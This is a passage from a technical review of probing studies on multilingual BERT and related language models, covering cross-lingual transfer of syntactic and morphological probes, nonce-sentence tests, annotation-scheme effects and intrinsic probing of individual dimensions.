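A probe trained on the 10 other languages averages 70.4 on the test language. That is 15.5 points above the better baseline, or 70% of the gain over that baseline from training on the test language itself. Such a probe should fail if mBERT kept a separate syntax for each language. This average is better evidence than the one for probes trained on the single best other language, because Chi and colleagues picked that language after seeing the results.

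They describe the syntactic subspaces, the parts of the vector space that B picks out, as transferable across all 11 languages, but their results for individual language pairs are more mixed. Of the 110 pairs, 22 score below the better baseline for the test language. When the test language is English or French, six of the ten source languages fall below it, including Arabic, Finnish and Latvian. On rank correlation, only eight pairs fall below the baseline, all of which involve Chinese. Transfer is therefore strong among European languages and from several of them into Arabic, and weak for Chinese.

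Shared subwords could explain some of the transfer, and the method can't rule this out for every language pair. But Czech and Arabic share few subwords because their scripts differ, and a probe trained on Czech still scores 68.6 on Arabic, compared with 57.1 for a baseline that links neighbouring words.

Chi and colleagues also measured the angles between the subspaces of different languages. The average angle ranged from about 54 degrees for French and Spanish to 62 degrees for Czech and Chinese, so the subspaces overlap only partly. Languages with smaller angles transferred better, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for UUAS. According to a note to the per-language figures, the comparison includes each language's transfer to itself, which always comes first in both rankings and so raises the correlation.

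Another experiment tested whether the probe depends on word order. French adjectives can come before or after the noun, while German ones come before it and Indonesian ones mostly after. Probes trained on languages with mostly prenominal adjectives found 84.3% of the links to French prenominal adjectives and 86.2% of those to postnominal ones. For probes trained on the other languages, the figures were 86.6% and 88.1%. The probes therefore found most of the links even when the adjectives were in an order that was rare or absent in training. However, the test is easy, because an adjective is usually next to its noun and a probe that tends to link neighbouring words would pass.

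### Clusters of grammatical relations

The probe never sees the names of relations, such as subject or object. To find out whether mBERT distinguishes them anyway, Chi and colleagues took each pair of a head and its dependent and computed

v = B(h_head − h_dependent)

Training pushes the squared length of the vector between a word and its syntactic head towards 1, whatever the relation, so only the vector's direction can distinguish a subject from an object. "Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT" plots 100,000 of these vectors, from all 11 of its languages, in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances.

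The vectors formed clusters that largely matched the UD relations, and the same relation in different languages fell in the same cluster. The clusters also differed from UD in several ways:

| Words | In UD | In mBERT's clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives before and after the noun | One relation | Two clusters |
| Definite and indefinite articles, possessives, demonstratives | One relation | Separate clusters, with definite articles at the start of a sentence apart from the others |
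| Negation (*not*) | Grouped with other adverbs | A cluster of its own |
| Relative pronouns as subjects (*the man who is hungry*) and words like *that* in *I know that she saw me* | Two relations | One cluster |
| Direct and indirect objects | Two relations | One cluster |
| Adjuncts such as *in the morning* | One relation | With subjects near the start of a sentence, otherwise with objects |

Some of these departures are sensible. An earlier version of UD had a separate relation for negation, and many linguists distinguish kinds of determiners. Others, like the split between adjectives, follow word order and separate words that a linguist would normally group together. The clusters for articles and negation may also reflect the specific words, since each language has only a few articles and negation words.

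Two comparisons support the claim that both training and the probe matter. With random layers, the clusters mostly corresponded to individual words (one for English *for*, another for French *pour*) and rarely grouped equivalent relations from different languages. When the researchers reduced the trained vectors to 32 dimensions by a standard method that ignores syntax, subjects and objects overlapped, and postnominal adjectives split up by language.

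But the evidence is visual. Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters match UD, and they saw no clear pattern when they used a linear projection instead of t-SNE for the final plot. They acknowledge that the method can't show whether mBERT uses these distinctions.

### Does the probe rely on word meaning?

A reader who sees the words *dog*, *chased* and *cat* can guess most of the tree from their meanings, without using grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether probes benefit from such cues. They trained the probes on normal English sentences and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, in which invented words with regular English endings replace many of the real ones. For example, "She reads long letters" might become "She proons long glicks", which has the same tree.

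"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) trained two probes on representations of ordinary sentences from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then tested them on grammatical nonsense sentences. One was the structural probe, and the other was a perceptron probe with the same parameterisation but trained to predict the correct spanning tree. On the nonsense sentences, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, although BERT still led a baseline of fastText and position vectors by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, BERT's lead in rank correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 over a baseline that ignores the words and picks the most common tree for each sentence length. GPT-2 fell slightly behind a baseline that links each word to the next (0.580 against 0.584).

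The strength of these baselines is as important as the drop. A sentence of five words has only 125 possible undirected trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding edge directions and the 36 UD relation labels raises the number to over a billion, so a full parse is much harder to get right by relying on common patterns.

Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The drop could come from the probes, which they trained on ordinary text because they didn't have enough invented words to train on Jabberwocky. Replacing real words with invented ones also removes more than meaning. A real verb carries information about whether it takes an object, and the model has seen its subwords many times in similar contexts.

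In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) built new sentences from real words. Their program replaces the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in UD sentences with words that occur elsewhere in the same treebank with the same word class and the same relations to their neighbours in the tree. Language-specific rules then correct details such as the choice between English *a* and *an*. They tested mBERT and mGPT (a multilingual model that uses only the preceding text as context) with a variant of the structural probe that also predicts the direction and label of each dependency. The table gives the percentage of words with both the correct head and the correct label.

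| Language | mBERT, original | mBERT, nonsense | mGPT, original | mGPT, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 47.2 | 53.4 | 39.9 |
| English | 67.9 | 63.8 | 52.2 | 45.7 |
| French | 70.4 | 66.1 | 64.0 | 57.3 |
| German | 80.2 | 76.2 | 79.9 | 71.8 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 63.6 |

mBERT keeps about 94% or more of its score in four languages and 85% in Arabic. Finding the head suffered more than naming the relation, for both models and in every language. Some of the loss may come from faulty sentences, since native speakers accepted only 72.5% of the German nonsense sentences as grammatical and 78.2% of the English ones.

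The results suggest that the probe on mBERT depends little on whether a sentence makes sense. The probe may still use the individual words, because a replacement noun that often serves as an object still looks like an object. The Jabberwocky test removes that cue too, which is probably one reason performance drops more there, although the models and scores also differ.

### Models trained on shuffled text

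If a probe detects syntactic trees that a model has learned, it should find fewer of them in a model that never saw normally ordered sentences. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, 2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on English text with the words of each sentence shuffled, either individually or in chunks of up to four. They trained another version on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, which also removes information about which words occur together.

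They tested each model with a parsing probe (not the structural probe) on UD English. They also tested the models' own predictions by masking a verb or another word and checking whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50% on this test.

| Training text | Parsing probe with hidden layers | Linear parsing probe | Verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences | Constructed sentence pairs |
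|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.4 | 66.3 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Chunks of four words shuffled | 78.0 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Single words shuffled | 69.3 | 56.2 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Words drawn at random | 74.2 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

With the linear probe, the model trained on random words scores within a point of the normal model, but their results on two agreement tests differ by 26 and 38 points. Probe scores vary considerably between training runs, by 7 points for the linear probe, and a third agreement test, which replaced the original words with random ones, showed no clear gap. Still, a parsing score is a poor guide to what a model learned from word order. Word identity, position and the probe's training on about 12,500 parsed sentences evidently account for much of the score.

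Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled models had still learned some word order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into subwords, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. From this, the models learned that nearby positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,000 examples to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 66% of the time for the model trained with single words shuffled, 81.5% for the normal model and 50% for a model without position vectors.

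The shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words. Its good probing score therefore partly reflects real information about local order, and its average is high partly because short links are common. This weakens the claim that probes find syntax where there is none, but not the finding that models with similar probe scores can behave very differently.

### The choice of annotation scheme

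UD links content words directly and attaches words like prepositions to them. In "She went to the city", *city* attaches to *went*, and *to* and *the* attach to *city*. An alternative scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes the preposition the head, so that *to* attaches to *went*, *city* to *to*, and *the* to *city*. The SUD tree is one level deeper. If a probe recovers UD trees better than SUD trees, mBERT's vectors may resemble UD more closely, or the shape of UD trees may just be easier to recover.

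Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained structural probes for distance and depth on mBERT and on monolingual ELMo models in 13 languages, once with UD and once with SUD, and combined the probes' predictions into directed trees. For mBERT, UD had the higher average score from layer 3 upwards. Its lead was 3 points at layer 7, and 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the lead exceeded 10 points in the middle layers. SUD tended to score higher in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mostly in the lowest and highest layers. However, one passage in the paper gives mBERT's scores for Turkish as 52 for UD and 43 for SUD, which doesn't fit that description.

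Cutting all treebanks to the size of the smallest hardly changed the preference for UD, so the amount of training data doesn't explain it. SUD trees also aren't harder to learn in general, since full parsers built on a fine-tuned BERT reached 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD.

The strength of the preference correlated with differences in tree shape. SUD trees are 5.9 levels high on average and UD trees 4.2. The gap is much larger in Japanese (8.2 against 4.4) than in Turkish (3.4 against 3.0). Tree shape may therefore explain much of UD's advantage, perhaps because long chains of links are harder to fit with distances than flat trees are. The result also depends on the language more than the average suggests, so it would be rash to conclude that mBERT has learned UD's analysis of prepositions.

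### Distance, depth and misleading nouns

An average score does not show which links a probe misses. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined these errors in BERT-large and two left-to-right models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They used English UD trees to train the structural probe and an extension, the polar probe, which is also trained so that the direction of the difference vectors reflects the type of relation. They then tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 constructed sentences.

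Accuracy fell when linked words were further apart in the sentence or their link was deeper in the tree. For links at depth 10, the probe did no better than distances between the model's raw vectors. In the constructed sentences, which separated these two factors, distance in the sentence mattered more than depth. Adding adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", increases their distance in the sentence but keeps their tree distance at 1. Three added words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The cat that the fox chases moves", inner subjects are deeper than outer ones but closer to their verbs, and the probe found them more easily.

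A single prepositional phrase was enough to mislead the probe. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to *cabinet* as well as to *keys*. It did worse when the two nouns had the same number, so that both could agree with the verb, and when the verb had the wrong form. People make similar mistakes with agreement, but they seldom misread such a simple sentence.

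The predictability of the words made little difference to the probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer from this that probes should handle nonsense better than long links. That fits the mBERT results on nonsense sentences made of real words better than the Jabberwocky results, since an unexpected real word still has a word class and usual roles that an invented word lacks.

They suggest several causes for the errors. Links between neighbouring words dominate the training data, so the probe may learn to prefer them. The models may encode trees in a curved space that no linear map can flatten, or may simply get some trees wrong. The first cause also applies to mBERT. In the 11 languages Chi and colleagues studied, between 41.5% and 57.1% of links join neighbouring words, based on the scores for linking each word to the next.

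The problems thus also occur in newer models, even one with 7 billion parameters. BERT-large linked the verb to the wrong noun somewhat less often, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to its reading in both directions. mBERT shares this advantage, but their sentences are all English, and richer case marking in another language might make it easier for the probe to tell a subject from a nearby noun.

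## Probes trained in one language and tested in another

A structural probe can recover much of the syntax of a language it was not trained on, which suggests that mBERT represents different languages in similar ways. Researchers run the same test on classifiers for word classes and grammatical features. In this design, called zero-shot transfer, they train a probe only on labelled words from one language, such as Croatian, and test it on another, such as Slovenian. mBERT itself was trained on text in both languages, so only the probe has had no training on Slovenian.

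### What success and failure mean

A linear probe predicts "noun" for a word vector x if w · x + b is positive. If a probe trained on Croatian also recognises Slovenian nouns, these nouns must lie further along w than other Slovenian words, and the threshold set by b must fall between the two groups. The languages then share a direction for the feature, at least roughly. Even if the Slovenian direction is at 60 degrees to w, half of the distance between the Slovenian groups still lies along w, which may be enough for the probe to separate them.

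Failure has more possible causes. In this invented example, each vector has two numbers and half of the words in each language are nouns:

| Word | Language A | Language B | Language B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (1, 0) | (4, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Other word | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) |

A probe trained on language A can label every word correctly by calling it a noun when the first number in its vector is positive. In language B that number is always positive, so the probe labels every word a noun and is right half the time, even though nouns differ from other words in the same way as in A. Centring, which means subtracting B's average vector, (3, 2), from each of its word vectors, corrects the probe's labels.

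A probe can also fail because mBERT uses a different direction for the feature in B, because it barely encodes the feature there, or because annotators of the two languages applied the label differently. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, also point to overfitting, since the development sentences that decide when training stops come from the training language, and an earlier stop might have been better for the other language. If a second probe trained on B also fails, the problem isn't the transfer.

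### One probe for all the features of a word

Shapiro and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen mBERT vectors in seven languages: Afrikaans, Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew, Korean, Spanish and Turkish. They used 800 training sentences per language and represented each word as the sum of its subword vectors from one layer. Each probe had a separate yes-or-no output for every label, such as "noun", "plural" or "third person", so it could give one word several labels. The number of labels ranged from 35 for Korean to 89 for Finnish.

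They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds). Within a language, the best scores over all labels ranged from 0.83 for Turkish to 0.97 for Spanish, and layer 6 scored highest.

They then tested the probes on Arabic, Chinese, Marathi, Slovenian, Tagalog and Yoruba. They also tested a multilingual probe, trained on all the languages except Korean. Nouns transferred well to all six test languages, and verbs nearly as well. Adjectives did not. Every probe had trouble with them in Chinese, and more still in Tagalog and Yoruba. These are some of the scores:

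| Trained on | Tested on | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | Slovenian | All | 0.70 |
| Hebrew | Arabic | All | 0.56 |
| Croatian | Slovenian | Conditional mood | 0.95 |
| Six languages | Tagalog | Verb | 0.90 |
| Best single language | Tagalog | Verb | 0.79 |
| Various | Test languages | Nominative case | 0 to 0.62 |

Shapiro and colleagues compare the 0.70 for Slovenian with a score of 0.76 for the Turkish probe on Turkish. But their results table gives 0.83 for that probe and 0.76 for the multilingual one, so the Slovenian score is probably less impressive than the comparison suggests.

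These scores are hard to judge without a baseline for the test language. The study's control tasks do not provide one, because they assign random labels to words of the training languages. A crude baseline is a probe that always answers "yes". If a share *p* of the words carries a label, this probe has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.40 for a class that makes up a quarter of all words and 0.18 for one that makes up a tenth. A score of 0.90 on Tagalog verbs is far above both. But the Tagalog test set has only 55 sentences and 292 words, so the multilingual probe's lead over the others may depend on a few verbs.

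Shapiro and colleagues conclude that mBERT represents nouns and verbs in a way that goes beyond individual languages, and that it hasn't connected Tagalog or Yoruba adjectives to those of other languages. The conclusion about nouns is reasonable, but the one about adjectives needs support from a probe trained on Yoruba adjectives, which the study lacks. mBERT's training text contained little Tagalog or Yoruba, so its vectors might encode little about adjectives in these languages. The failure on Chinese is more interesting because Chinese has a large Wikipedia, which makes a lack of training text a less likely explanation.

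The multilingual probe scored 0.03 to 0.07 lower than the single-language probes when tested on the training languages, but its selectivity was higher, for example 0.50 against 0.29 for Afrikaans. Shapiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the multilingual probe memorises less. That is likely, but partly just because it has to fit random labels for the vocabulary of six languages with about as many weights as a single-language probe, so it is bound to do worse on the control task.

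### Subjects and objects in 24 languages

Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subjecthood*, used transfer to study a property that no single sentence displays. Languages have to distinguish the subject of a transitive verb ("The lawyer chased the dog") from its object. The subject of an intransitive verb ("The lawyer laughed") has no object to be confused with, and languages with case usually give it the same form as one of the other two. English pronouns and Basque nouns make different choices:

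| Role | English | Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive subject | *She* saw the boy | *Gizonak* mutila ikusi du ("The man has seen the boy") |
| Intransitive subject | *She* has come | *Gizona* etorri da ("The man has come") |
| Object | The boy saw *her* | Mutilak *gizona* ikusi du ("The boy has seen the man") |

English groups transitive and intransitive subjects together, a pattern called nominative alignment. Basque groups intransitive subjects with objects, which is called ergative alignment. Hindi and Urdu use ergative marking in only some constructions.

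For each of 24 languages, Papadimitriou and colleagues took 1,012 transitive subjects and 1,012 objects from UD, the largest balanced set that the Basque treebank allowed. They used nouns and proper nouns but no pronouns, and kept the subjects of passive verbs for a separate test. At each of mBERT's 13 levels they trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 64 units to tell subjects from objects. In most languages, accuracy exceeded 90% at around layers 7 to 10.

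They then applied the classifiers to intransitive subjects, which were not in the training data. Most classifiers usually labelled these as subjects, though less often than they did transitive subjects. The gap was largest for Basque, Hindi and Urdu. Finnish and Estonian also leaned towards objects, perhaps because some of their intransitive subjects take the partitive case, as many objects do.

A Basque probe could produce this result from endings alone, because ergative nouns in the training data end in *-k*, while intransitive subjects, like objects, do not. Papadimitriou and colleagues acknowledge that surface forms reflect grammatical roles in languages with case, so they also ran the test across languages.

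At layer 10, classifiers trained on one language and tested on another were right 82.6% of the time on average, against 50% by chance, and several pairs exceeded 90%. Accuracy was not notably higher when the training and test languages were the same. English was not an especially good training language or an especially easy test language, which is reassuring because so much other work in this field leans towards English. Classifiers trained on Basque, Hindi and Urdu gave intransitive subjects in other languages a probability of being subjects about 0.11 lower than the other classifiers did (p < 0.05). English nouns have no ergative ending, so the probe must have picked up something more general. But Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar, so this result rests on about two independent cases.

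What the classifiers picked up is not purely syntactic:

- **Animacy.** In languages whose treebanks mark it, animate nouns were more likely to get the answer "subject", by about 0.16 in probability, with the grammatical role held constant.
- **Case.** Nominative or ergative nouns were more likely to get it than nouns in other cases, by about 0.15, again with the role held constant.
- **Passives.** In "The lawyer was chased by a cat", *lawyer* is the grammatical subject but undergoes the action. The classifiers were undecided about such nouns, even at layers where they separated ordinary subjects from objects well.

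Papadimitriou and colleagues read this as support for the view from functional linguistics that being a subject is a matter of degree and depends on meaning as well as structure. The training data may instead have encouraged a shortcut. Transitive subjects tend to be people who act, and objects tend to be inanimate, so a classifier can label many nouns correctly from animacy and agency, even if mBERT also encodes grammatical role independently of meaning. Training on sentences that reverse the usual animacy, such as "The stone hit the girl", would help to distinguish these explanations. The same shortcut could account for some of the transfer between languages, since people are animate in every language.

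### Shared subwords and scripts

A probe may also transfer because the two languages have words in common. Slovenian and Croatian share several auxiliaries, such as *bi*, which marks the conditional. Shapiro and colleagues attribute the score of 0.95 on conditional mood to these shared auxiliaries. The probe may need little more than the vector of *bi* to recognise the conditional.

Pires and colleagues fine-tuned models to find names in text and measured how much transfer between 16 languages depends on shared subwords. English BERT was the baseline, because it can transfer only through the subwords that languages share. Its score fell as the overlap shrank and was near zero for languages with different scripts. mBERT's score hardly depended on the overlap, and ranged from 40% to 70% even for language pairs with almost no overlap.

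They found the same for part-of-speech tags. After fine-tuning on Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, mBERT tagged Hindi in Devanagari with 91.1% accuracy. The different scripts rule out shared subwords as the explanation, but Hindi and Urdu are mutually intelligible, so the result doesn't show much about distant languages. Between English and Japanese, accuracy was only 49.4%.

Word order may explain part of that failure. Transfer between languages that put the verb between subject and object averaged 81.6% accuracy, while transfer from those languages to verb-final ones averaged 66.5%. But transfer from verb-final languages was about as accurate to each other (64.2%) as to the first group (64.0%), so a shared word order isn't enough for good transfer. The verb-final group includes Basque, Japanese, Tamil and Turkish, which differ in many other ways.

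K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed the overlap altogether. They trained small BERT models on two languages each, pairing another language with either ordinary English or "Fake-English". To make Fake-English, they replaced every English character with one that occurs in no other language, keeping the grammar and word order the same. They fine-tuned the models on English or Fake-English and tested them on the other language. The table shows accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives 33%. For the last column, they also shuffled the words of both languages during pretraining.

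| Test language | English | Fake-English | Fake-English, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 |

Scores fall by at most 1.4 points when all shared subwords are removed, but by 8 to 17 points when word order is lost. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) reports a similar experiment with a language and a copy of it in another script, although real languages differ in more than their script. A model trained on both transferred between them about as well as if it had seen labelled data for the copy, and a model trained on only one language did far worse.

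These studies show that mBERT can transfer between languages without shared subwords, but a given probe may still use them. For a probe on frozen vectors, the simplest control is to test it on a language with a different script. The Hebrew probe did better on Arabic than any other single-language probe. Because the two languages have different scripts, its advantage more likely comes from their related grammar than from shared subwords. For languages in the same script, researchers can remove test words whose subwords occur in the training data, or run the same probe on a monolingual model.

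### Language identity in the vectors

mBERT's vectors reveal which language the input is in. Libovický and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the language of a sentence, out of 73, from the average of its subword vectors. It was right 96.0% of the time, against less than 2% for guessing. After they centred the vectors of each language, a newly trained classifier was still right 85.3% of the time.

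Centring therefore removes some of the information about language but leaves much of it, probably because languages differ by more than a constant offset. It does make translations easier to match. When Libovický and colleagues looked for each sentence's translation by picking the closest vector in the other language, centring raised average accuracy over 30 language pairs from 77.6% to 83.8%. A linear map fitted to translated sentences raised it to 98.3%, so much of the remaining difference between languages is also linear.

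Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, tested whether mBERT's predictions depend on information about language identity. They trained a linear classifier to tell English word vectors in the last layer from those of another language, such as Spanish. They then removed the direction it relied on and trained another classifier on what was left, doing this four times in all. Finally, they enlarged the removed parts, set their signs so that all of them pointed towards Spanish, and added them back.

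For an English sentence like "I ate a ▢", this raised the probability of Spanish words and lowered that of English ones, while words from a third language changed little. The correct translation became more probable in 98% of cases and a random word of the same language in 93%, so the change favoured Spanish in general rather than the Spanish word for "cherry" specifically. mBERT seems to keep the choice of language partly separate from the choice of meaning, which transfer requires.

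For zero-shot probes, language identity mostly causes false failures, because an offset can push all the words of a language to one side of the threshold, as in the invented example. The obvious control is to centre each language's vectors, which needs no labels. Neither Shapiro and colleagues nor Papadimitriou and colleagues did this, so some of their weaker transfer results might improve with centring. Removing the directions that encode language is more thorough but riskier. When Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the removal until the classifier could no longer identify the language, which took around 32 rounds for XLM-R, the model's predictions turned to gibberish.

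Language identity can also cause false successes, but only for probes trained on several languages at once. Such a probe can combine the information that a sentence is Turkish with cues specific to Turkish, and so do well on each training language without any representation shared across languages. Testing the probe on a language outside the training set avoids this problem.

### Annotation and label frequencies

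Even a perfect shared direction will not help if the labels mean different things. Shapiro and colleagues give the F1 for nominative case when the probe had one training language and when it had six:

| Probe | Afrikaans | Croatian | Finnish | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on that language | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Trained on six languages | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

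They suggest that mBERT encodes nominative case separately in each language, but note that the Spanish treebank marks it only on pronouns, while the Turkish one marks it on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Spanish nouns that are the subjects of their sentences are therefore labeled "not nominative", which trains the probe to ignore the kind of word that is labeled nominative in Turkish. These labels alone could explain the drop to 0.14, whatever mBERT encodes, and the same is true of some of the low transfer scores.

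Researchers can avoid this problem by training and testing on comparable words, such as nouns in languages whose nouns carry case. Adjectives are harder to compare across languages. A Chinese adjective can be the predicate of a sentence without a verb like "to be", and linguists have long argued over whether such words are verbs. When a probe trained on Spanish adjectives is tested on Chinese, its answer may therefore be correct under one analysis but wrong under the one the treebank uses.

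UD also limited what Papadimitriou and colleagues could label. They counted a subject as transitive only if its verb had an object in the sentence. In languages where speakers can leave out the object, "the lawyer read" can mean "the lawyer read it", but *lawyer* would still be counted as an intransitive subject.

Label frequencies matter because a probe's constant b reflects how common a label was in training. Suppose that 10% of the words in language A carry a label and 30% in language B, but that labelled words have the same distribution of vectors in both languages, as do unlabelled words. A probability *p* corresponds to log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −2.20 for 10% and −0.85 for 30%. A probe trained on A therefore gives every word in B log-odds that are 1.35 too low. If a word in B has a true probability of 70%, or log-odds of 0.85, the probe computes 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50, a probability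 of 38%, and predicts "no" although "yes" is more likely.

Balanced training and test sets solve this, and Papadimitriou and colleagues balanced their training data. Where balancing would discard too much data, researchers can use a ranking score, as Mikhailov and colleagues did, because a wrong constant does not affect it. Centring can make the problem worse. If nouns made up 90% of language B in the invented example, its average would be (3.8, 2), and the centred nouns would lie only 0.2 above the threshold. With realistic variation between words, many would fall below it.

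### Grammaticality probes in newer models

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, applied the transfer test to grammaticality, a property of whole sentences. They studied 25 models that, unlike mBERT, read only the preceding context. Their probe subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical training sentences from that of the grammatical ones to get θ, and classifies a new sentence as grammatical if θ · x is positive. Here x is the last layer's vector for the sentence's final punctuation mark, minus the average vector for that mark.

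The data consist mostly of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, so both labels are equally common. As a baseline, Li and Kim fitted the same probe to shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than this baseline's and at least 5 percentage points above it.

For the transfer test, Li and Kim chose the five models with the strongest results in English, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen3 families, and added German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. Probes trained and tested on different grammatical phenomena within one of these languages averaged 61.4% accuracy, compared with 66.6% in English. Both figures are modest, since guessing gives 50%, but Li and Kim deliberately used a weak probe and did not search for the best layer.

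In all five models, fewer probes succeeded when they were trained on English and tested on the other languages. The drop was small for the two Llama models and large for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. In tests of all the language pairs, transfer succeeded for many pairs but not all, and the results varied by model. Some models therefore have a direction for grammaticality that is shared across languages, but a model can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in several languages without a shared direction that this probe can find.

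Li and Kim connect Llama's results to its explicitly multilingual training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 was also trained on many languages. Offsets between languages may explain part of the difference. Subtracting the average full-stop vector removes the identity of the punctuation mark, but if the average covers several languages, each language keeps its own offset. Centring each language separately would show whether the failing pairs lack a common direction or only a common threshold.

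## Which dimensions of the vectors carry each feature

A probe that transfers between languages usually relies on a direction that uses all 768 dimensions of the vector. Some researchers have instead looked for the few dimensions that matter most for a feature and counted how many of them two languages share. This is known as intrinsic probing, and many papers on it call the dimensions neurons.

### A probe that needs training only once

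Finding the 50 dimensions that best predict Russian case means comparing subsets, and 768 dimensions have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets. The usual shortcut is a greedy search, which tries every dimension alone, keeps the one that best predicts case on held-out words, then tries adding each of the other 767, and so on. With an ordinary probe this is still too slow, because every candidate set needs its own training run. Choosing 50 dimensions takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 runs for one feature in one language.

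Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided the repeated training with a Gaussian probe. For each value *v* of a feature, such as "plural", it fits a bell-shaped distribution N to the vectors of the words with that value. The distribution has a mean μ_v and a covariance matrix S_v, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of *v* for a new vector h:

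p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, S_v) / Σ_u p(u) N(h; μ_u, S_u)

To remove a dimension, the researcher deletes its entry from each mean and its row and column from each covariance matrix. This gives exactly the Gaussian for the other dimensions, so the researcher can test every subset after training the probe once.

Suppose singular nouns average −1 on one dimension and plural nouns average +1, both with a variance of 1, and the two are equally common. For a noun with the value 0.5, the odds of plural to singular are exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−1.5²/2) = e, so the probability of "plural" is 73%. For each dimension, the search adds up the log probabilities that the probe gives to the correct labels, and it picks the dimension with the highest total.

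Greedy search can miss the best set of dimensions. Suppose dimension A holds the number of a noun plus a lot of noise, dimension B holds the same noise alone, and dimension C holds the number with a moderate amount of different noise. A minus B gives the number exactly, but greedy search picks C first because it is the best single dimension, and after that neither A nor B adds much without the other.

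In 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that, on average, dimensions of mBERT's last layer beyond the first 35 or so added little information about the labels. For fastText, the number was about 10. Two fastText dimensions accounted for 31% of the entropy of the labels, about twice as much as two mBERT dimensions, but with 50 dimensions fastText's lead was only 5 percentage points. For English verbs, two mBERT dimensions largely separated past from present.

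### A probe trained on random subsets

The Gaussian probe fails where the values in a dimension do not follow a bell curve. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, trained a linear classifier to work with any subset of dimensions instead. They treat the subset C as a hidden variable and average over all possible subsets:

p_θ(π | h) = Σ_C p(C) p_θ(π | C, h)

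Here π is the label, θ stands for the probe's weights, and p(C) is the same for every subset. Nobody can compute a sum with 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the labelled words:

Σ_n log p_θ(π_n | h_n) ≥ Σ_n ( E_{C∼q} [ log p_θ(π_n, C | h_n) ] + H(q) )

The new element is q, a distribution over subsets of dimensions that training adjusts along with the probe. In its simpler version, q includes each dimension *d* independently with probability w_d / (1 + w_d), where w_d is a trained weight. The expectation is higher when the probe predicts labels well from subsets drawn from q. The program estimates it by drawing five subsets at a time and setting the dimensions outside each subset to zero. The entropy H(q) is higher when q spreads its probability over many subsets, which discourages the probe from specialising in one. The bound holds because the logarithm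 of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. After training, a greedy search picks the dimensions without retraining the probe.

Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the average accuracy on randomly chosen mBERT dimensions, in percent, for 29 combinations of language and feature:

| Probe | 10 dimensions | 50 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
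|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable | 62 | 70 | 86 | 92 | 94 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 80 | 88 | 88 | 87 |
| Linear, trained on all dimensions | 51 | 59 | 77 | 88 | 95 |

A probe given a random third of the vector's dimensions reaches 86% to 88% accuracy, so mBERT stores these features redundantly across many dimensions. Many sets of 50 dimensions must do almost equally well, and small differences in the data can decide which one a search returns.

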